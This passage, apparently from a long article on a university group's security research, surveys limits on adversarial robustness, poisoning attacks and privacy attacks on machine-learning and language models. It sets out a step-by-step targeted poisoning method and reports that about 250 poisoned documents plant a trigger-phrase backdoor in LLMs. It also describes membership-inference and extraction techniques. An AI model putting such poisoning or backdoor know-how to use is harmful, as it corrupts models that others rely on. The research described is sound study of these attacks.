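The best possible choice of boxes gives an estimate that converges to the true h as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, but the program isn't guaranteed to find that choice. The table compares its estimates with some of the most robust models of the time, with α set close to each model's error rate. For L2 changes, the program used balls instead of boxes.

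| Dataset and budget | Adversarial risk of trained model | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞, 0.3 | 10.70% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 52.96% | 29.21% |
| MNIST, L2, 1.5 | 20.00% | 2.12% |

Apart from sampling error, the estimated minimum can only be too high, because a better search might find a region that expands less. So concentration explains at most 29 of the 53 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and the rest must have another cause.

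In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which lowered the CIFAR-10 estimate for classifiers with 5% error from 18.1% to 6.3%. The boxes had given an estimate of 90% on simulated Gaussian data where the true value was 26%. The MNIST estimate at a budget of 0.3 also fell, from 7.2% to 1.8%, so the trained model probably appeared close to the limit in 2019 because the estimate was loose.

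### Label uncertainty

With concentration largely ruled out, the estimated limits were so loose that they explained almost nothing. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) argued that the limits were also unrealistic, because h depends only on where the inputs lie and shuffling all the labels would not change it.

Their example has two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, well away from the boundary between the classes. A classifier with this error region would classify every borderline input correctly and fail on the easiest ones. Ordinary training methods are unlikely to produce such a classifier, so its robustness is not a meaningful target.

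Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions where mistakes are plausible. If a share p of people give an image its official label, and the most popular other label gets a share q, the image's label uncertainty is 1 − p + q. An image labelled "cat" that 70% of people call a cat and 20% call a dog scores 0.5. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The calculation requires several people's judgements of each image, which most datasets lack, but another group had collected them for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

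The images that leading robust models got wrong had an average score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Restricting the search to error regions with an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. Both estimates are for a budget of 8/255 and classifiers with at least 8% error on normal images. The best such model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, reached 66% at the time.

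A classifier that gets 8% of images wrong before any attack can't exceed 92% robust accuracy. Concentration lowers that limit by about 2 points and uncertain labels lower it by another 8, to about 82%, which is still 16 points above the best model. The 82% limit isn't firm, because the 0.17 threshold comes from existing models and wouldn't apply to a model that made different kinds of mistakes. A better search could also raise the estimated limit, as the half-spaces had done.

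Label uncertainty was less useful as a defence. When one robust model abstained on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. The human votes used to measure that uncertainty would also be unavailable when a model is in use.

Later models closed part of the gap. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini and colleagues reported about 75% robust accuracy on the same RobustBench task, with 6% error on normal images. Their model built on one by Bartoldson and colleagues, who predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with more computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. This estimate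 supports the idea that ambiguous images limit robustness, but it suggests a limit higher than 82%.

### Poisoning a model towards a target

The group also looked for limits on poisoning attacks, starting with how much bad data an attacker needs. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) divided the attack into two stages. The attacker first chooses a target model θ_p that already misbehaves in the desired way, and then looks for training points that will lead the victim to it. The second stage repeats three steps:

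1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the point (x, y) with the largest value of l(θ_t; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y), where l is the training loss.
3. Add that point to the poison.

The attack chooses the point where the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's, so training on it moves the victim model towards the target. This largest difference in loss also measures the distance between the two models. For convex models, such as logistic regression and linear support vector machines, Suya and colleagues proved that with suitable regularisation this distance shrinks at least as fast as log T / T after T poisoning points, up to a constant. Target models that fit the clean data well are easier to reach.

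They also proved a lower bound on the number of points that any attack needs. Leaving out the regularisation terms, it is

[L(θ_p) − L(θ)] / max[l(θ; x, y) − l(θ_p; x, y)],

where L is the total loss on the clean data, θ is any rival model, and the maximum is over all possible points. The numerator is the rival's lead over the target on clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned point can reduce it. If the lead is 500 and each point can remove at most 2, then with fewer than 250 points the rival still has the lower loss, and training won't produce the target.

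One experiment used Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether people have high incomes. The attacker wanted a support vector machine to misclassify a cluster of low-income people. Adding 1,866 poisoned points reduced accuracy on this group from 100% to 0.5%, compared with 15.4% for the best earlier attack of this type using the same number of points. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than 1,667 points, the lower bound. But 1,866 points is 12% of the size of the clean training set, and the attacker knew all the training data, could add any points and faced no defence.

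### Data that resists poisoning

The amount of poisoned data needed varied greatly between datasets. On MNIST 1–7, where the task is to tell ones from sevens, raising a support vector machine's error to about 14% took 6,192 points, nearly half the size of the clean training set. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, adding 169 points to the 1,800 training examples raised the error to 28%.

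In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated whether datasets that withstand known poisoning attacks are inherently resistant or researchers just hadn't found the right attack. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise a model's overall error. They first worked out the best possible attack for a simple case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution on a line and the attacker can add points only between −u and u. The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends of this range, with the wrong labels. This moves the boundary between the classes or, if u is large enough, reverses which side the model assigns to which class. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and a reversal raises it to 97.7%. Both effects are harder to achieve when the classes are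 far apart relative to their spread and u is small.

For real data, they projected the inputs onto the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes. They then compared the separation between the classes with the spread within them and with the range open to the attacker. The table shows how the best known attacks affect linear support vector machines when the poison equals 3% of the clean data.

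| Dataset | Clean error | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly, since Adult has by far the highest clean error but poisoning barely raises it. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, although for Adult they predict the increase only when the examples that the clean model already gets wrong are excluded. The evidence for real data is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and an undiscovered attack could still do more damage. Filtering out extreme training points, which narrows the attacker's range, reduced the poisoned error on Enron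 only slightly, from 34.8% to 28.8%.

A dataset that resists an indiscriminate attack can also still be vulnerable to a more selective one. Adult is among the most resistant datasets in the table, but in the 2020 experiment the attacker made a model misclassify almost everyone in one group, though with about four times as much poison.

The proofs in both papers cover only simple models, and large language models can be much easier to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the attacks on linear models, clean data counteracts the poison,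 so an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. Clean documents without the trigger do little to counteract the backdoor, which may be why the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant.

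## Privacy leaks and the auditing of language models, 2018 to 2026

### Differential privacy at usable settings

The group's distributed learning methods protected training data with differential privacy, and simple models trained this way stayed accurate at an ε of 0.5. Neural networks usually need much larger values to stay accurate, and one early system used an ε of 369,200. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) tested how much protection large values give.

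Jayaraman and Evans trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on 10,000 records, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. Then they ran membership inference attacks on those records (the members) and on 10,000 others (the non-members). One attack, by Samuel Yeom and colleagues, flags a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. This works because most models fit their training data better than new data. Jayaraman and Evans measured leakage as the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged. A score of 0 means the attack did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it identified every record correctly.

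Yeom and colleagues had proved that differential privacy with δ = 0 limits this leakage to e^ε − 1. That bound reaches 1, the maximum possible leakage, at ε = 0.69, so it is uninformative for larger values. A tighter bound, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), allows leakage of up to 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10.

None of the neural networks was close to useful at values of ε small enough for these bounds to be meaningful. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the best methods still lost about 24% of the unprotected model's accuracy at ε = 100. At ε = 1,000, where the guarantee is worthless, the strongest attack reached a leakage of 0.399. Logistic regression on the same images lost almost no accuracy at ε = 50, and its leakage was about 0.10 even at ε = 1,000.

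The low figure for logistic regression is weak evidence that the noise protected the data, because only 56% of the records that the attack flagged were members even when the model had no protection. The true risk lies between the lower bound on leakage shown by an attack and the upper bound set by the guarantee. At ε = 100 or 1,000 that gap is very wide, and Jayaraman and Evans warned that "attacks only get better".

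Comparing systems by ε can also mislead. Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and there are several ways to calculate the total. A tighter calculation allows less noise for the same ε, so the model is more accurate but also leaks more. In the logistic regression tests, one method at ε = 10 gave about the same accuracy and leakage as another at ε = 500.

### When members are rare

The 2019 tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, as most research did. But an attacker who wants to know which of a city's residents were patients at a particular hospital faces far more non-members than members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, therefore asked how often an attack is right when it flags someone as a member.

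Suppose an attack flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members. Among 1,000 of each, it flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it is right 60% of the time. If there are 10,000 non-members, it flags 4,000 of them along with the same 600 members, and is right only 13% of the time. Picking people at random would be right 9% of the time. In general, with γ non-members for every member,

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR),

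where TPR is the share of members flagged and FPR the share of non-members flagged. The leakage score from 2019 is 0.2 in both cases, so it misses the difference entirely.

Older attacks did badly on this measure, partly because some non-members look exactly like members. In a set of shopping records, nearly 10% of non-members had a loss of zero, so no loss threshold could separate them from the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues designed an attack, Merlin, that adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss rises. Training tends to push the loss towards a local minimum at each training record, so the loss should rise more often for members. A second attack, Morgan, flags a record as a member only if Merlin's count is high and the loss is low but not extremely low. The table shows the precision of each attack on the shopping records, using the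 thresholds that gave the highest precision.

| Attack | Equal numbers | Ten non-members per member |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom) | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Classifier trained on similar models (Shokri) | 73.4% | 33.1% |
| Merlin | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Morgan | 98.0% | 97.5% |

Morgan is precise, but in the balanced test it identified only about 0.1% of members, or roughly ten people out of 10,000. This is little use to an attacker who wants a full list, but the leak is serious for those ten people, and an average over all the records would hide it.

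Morgan's results also supported the 2019 warning. The attack achieved 95% precision in the balanced test against models trained with ε = 10, compared with about 60% for the two older attacks. These models were still too inaccurate to be useful, so a practical model would need an even larger ε.

### Attribute inference or a good guess?

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attribute inference with imputation. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a person's record uses a model to infer the rest, such as the person's ethnicity. Several papers had reported successful attacks. But statisticians have long used imputation, which fills gaps in data using correlations between attributes and requires no access to the model.

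The black-box attacks mostly did little better than imputation. The best of them predicted race in census data correctly 83% of the time, compared with 82% for imputation. Always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time, and some published attacks did worse.

In these tests, the attacker had plenty of data from the same population. Jayaraman and Evans then gave the attacker less data and added a white-box attack that looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value. In the test below, the attacker tried to find Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. The figures show the share of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses that were right.

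| Records available to the attacker | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Best black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Best white-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker who has 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model, but access to the model's neurons doubles the success rate of an attacker who has only 50, because the model has learned patterns in the population that the attacker doesn't know. Most of this risk is therefore no greater for people in the training data than for anyone else from the same population.

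It also means that differential privacy doesn't help, because a pattern shared by thousands of patients barely depends on any one record. Removing the most vulnerable records from the training data didn't help either. Many researchers would consider learning such patterns to be science rather than a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans replied that this is true only if the attacker already knows the population well, and the results with 50 records support their claim.

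### Distribution inference

Sometimes the pattern itself is the secret. A lender may not want outsiders to learn the racial make-up of its past customers from its loan-scoring model, for example. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, defined this kind of attack as a game:

1. The attacker chooses two hypotheses about the training data. For a company's spam filter, these might be that 50% or 80% of the emails have a negative tone.
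2. The trainer picks one of the hypotheses at random, samples a dataset that fits it, and trains a model.
3. The attacker receives the model and guesses which hypothesis the trainer picked.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of guessing 80% when that is the true figure, minus the probability of guessing 80% when it is not. In this example, a correct guess shortly before the company reports its results might reveal that business is going badly.

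An attacker's advantage is hard to interpret by itself, because a training set with 50% negative emails is much easier to tell apart from one with 80% than from one with 51%. Suri and Evans therefore converted each result into the number of training records that would reveal as much. When the choice is between 50% and 80%, an attacker who sees one random email and guesses 80% if its tone is negative, and 50% otherwise, is right 65% of the time. The best guess from ten emails is right about 85% of the time, and from 50 emails about 99%. A model that lets the attacker guess correctly 85% of the time leaks about as much as ten emails would.

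In some settings, the strongest white-box attacks revealed as much as dozens of records would have. That is a tiny part of most training sets, but as the example shows, it can be enough to answer the attacker's question. These attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many models on each kind of data and then train another classifier to tell the models apart. Simple black-box attacks often did just as well.

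Differential privacy for single records can't prevent this. Raising the share of negative emails from 50% to 80% in a set of 10,000 means replacing 3,000 of them. At ε = 0.5, differential privacy limits the change in any output's probability to a factor of e^0.5 when one record is replaced, but the limit for 3,000 records is e^1500, which is too large to offer any useful protection. Most differentially private methods aim to report totals and averages as accurately as possible. Deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't work either, because other attributes are correlated with it. Suri and Evans knew of no effective defence.

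The definition also has weaknesses. It requires the attacker to start with two specific hypotheses, although Suri and Evans also showed attacks that estimate a proportion directly. And it doesn't establish which properties should be secret, since the purpose of training is to learn about a distribution.

### Membership inference on language models

Authors and publishers want to know whether companies trained large language models on their work, and membership inference is one way to try to find out. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Because the training data was a public collection called the Pile, the researchers knew exactly what it contained. They took the non-members from the Pile's test set.

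They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Against the largest model, the best attack scored 0.558 on the Pile as a whole and 0.579 on Wikipedia articles. Only code from GitHub gave results above 0.6.

One reason is that language models train on most of their text about once, so they have little chance to overfit. With another family of models, the attacks worked better the more times a model had trained on its data. The other reason is that new documents repeat a lot of old text. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the medical papers left out of the training data also appeared in that data.

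Other researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7, but their members and non-members came from different periods. Duan and colleagues recreated this situation by keeping the Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, and using articles from August 2023 onwards as non-members. The best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. An attack can do well on such a test by recognising newer topics and vocabulary, without detecting membership. In the abstract, Duan and colleagues attributed the earlier successes to this kind of shift, but in the body of the paper they said they could not reproduce the original experiments and called it "inconclusive" whether dates explained the whole difference.

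They also questioned whether exact membership is worth detecting, since someone worried about a leaked product launch would hardly care if the leaked text differed from the original by one word. When they replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) in a training document, one attack flagged the altered copy less than 1% of the time, at a threshold where it flagged 10% of genuine non-members.

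Later work shows that not all attacks perform this close to chance. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that compares the target with many reference models, which usually takes too much computation for language models. It worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This is clearly better than chance but far too weak to prove that a company used a particular document.

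A publisher with many documents is in a better position. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models if it combines evidence from several documents. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, with normally distributed scores. Averaging the scores of 100 independent documents would raise the AUC to about 0.90. Documents from one source are rarely independent, so the actual gain would be smaller, and the comparison set still has to match in date and subject.

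### The cost of extracting text

A language model can also reproduce its training text word for word. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) proved in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that strong differential privacy or resistance to membership inference does not guarantee safety from this, although many people assume it does. They also proved that a model that is safe from reproducing its training text may still lack those protections.

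Privacy guarantees limit how much the training data changes the probability of an output, but extraction depends on the probability itself. A model might complete a famous passage correctly 50% of the time without having trained on a certain copy of it, and 60% of the time after training on that copy. The change is small, so the copy is hard to detect, but anyone can get the passage in about two attempts. The probability of an obscure sentence might instead rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion. That increase is strong evidence that the model trained on the sentence, but an attacker would need about a billion attempts to extract it.

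Liu and colleagues took their measure from cryptography, where security of b bits means an attack takes about 2^b operations. A model service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it produce any protected sequence of l tokens. At b = 0 one query is enough, and at b = 32 the attacker needs about 4.3 billion.

To estimate b, they give the model the protected text and record the rank of each correct next token among the model's predictions. If the correct token has rank r, at least r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed 1/r. An attacker who controls the sampling settings can get close to this limit by allowing only the top r tokens and making them almost equally likely. The attacker's best chance of extracting a whole sequence is the product of the limits for its tokens. For five tokens with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and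 4, this is 1/8, so b is 3 and the attacker needs about eight queries. The service's b is the lowest value for any sequence in the protected data.

This attacker is unrealistically strong, since nobody could choose the ideal setting for each token without already knowing the text. But tests with fixed settings underestimate what an attacker could extract. If a test samples only from the model's top 40 tokens, any sequence containing a token of rank 41 appears impossible to extract, even though an attacker could change the setting. When a service reveals probabilities for only a few top tokens, the method uses the model's ordinary probability for all lower-ranked tokens, so the result is a practical estimate rather than a strict limit.

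Liu and colleagues tested defences on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using text from books. At b = 32, an attacker could extract 20% of the sequences from the original model. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid reproducing text reduced this to 0.4%, and also limiting access to token probabilities reduced it to 0.03%. Since b = 32 allows billions of queries per sequence, the 20% greatly overstates what an ordinary user could obtain, and the relative improvement is more informative.

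Training the older GPT-2 on emails with differential privacy also reduced extraction. Making ε smaller helped little more, particularly for sequences of ten tokens, as one would expect if ε controls a different risk. The texts most exposed to extraction only partly overlapped with those most exposed to membership inference, so an audit that tests only membership could miss some of the texts most exposed to extraction.

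Extracting a text from a model is also poor evidence that the text was in its training data. Some text that was never in the training data was also easy to extract, because it was predictable or resembled other text. The output may be a problem for a copyright holder whether or not the model was trained on that text.

### Bias, censorship and public work

The group's audits of language models now extend beyond privacy. In 2025, Cyberey and Evans found that refusals and suppressed reasoning can be identified in a language model's internal representations, which makes it possible to control this censorship. In a paper for a May 2025 workshop on negative results, Cyberey, Ji and Evans reported that common bias metrics do not reliably show which groups are disadvantaged when a model's predictions are used to decide who gets a job or another scarce opportunity.

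In 2025, Evans testified as an expert witness on privacy in *US v. Google*, the antitrust case over internet search. He appeared for the federal government and what his University of Virginia group's home page describes as 52 state partners. The court had to weigh competitors' need for Google's search data against the privacy of the people who made the searches. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of this data with qualified competitors, subject to privacy safeguards.

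Evans has recently taught a course on AI and humanity, and in spring 2025 he helped the law professor Tom Nachbar teach one on AI law. The law course is more technical than most, and its students build their own chatbots. Nachbar wanted future lawyers to understand the technology well enough to know what to ask when a case involves AI.
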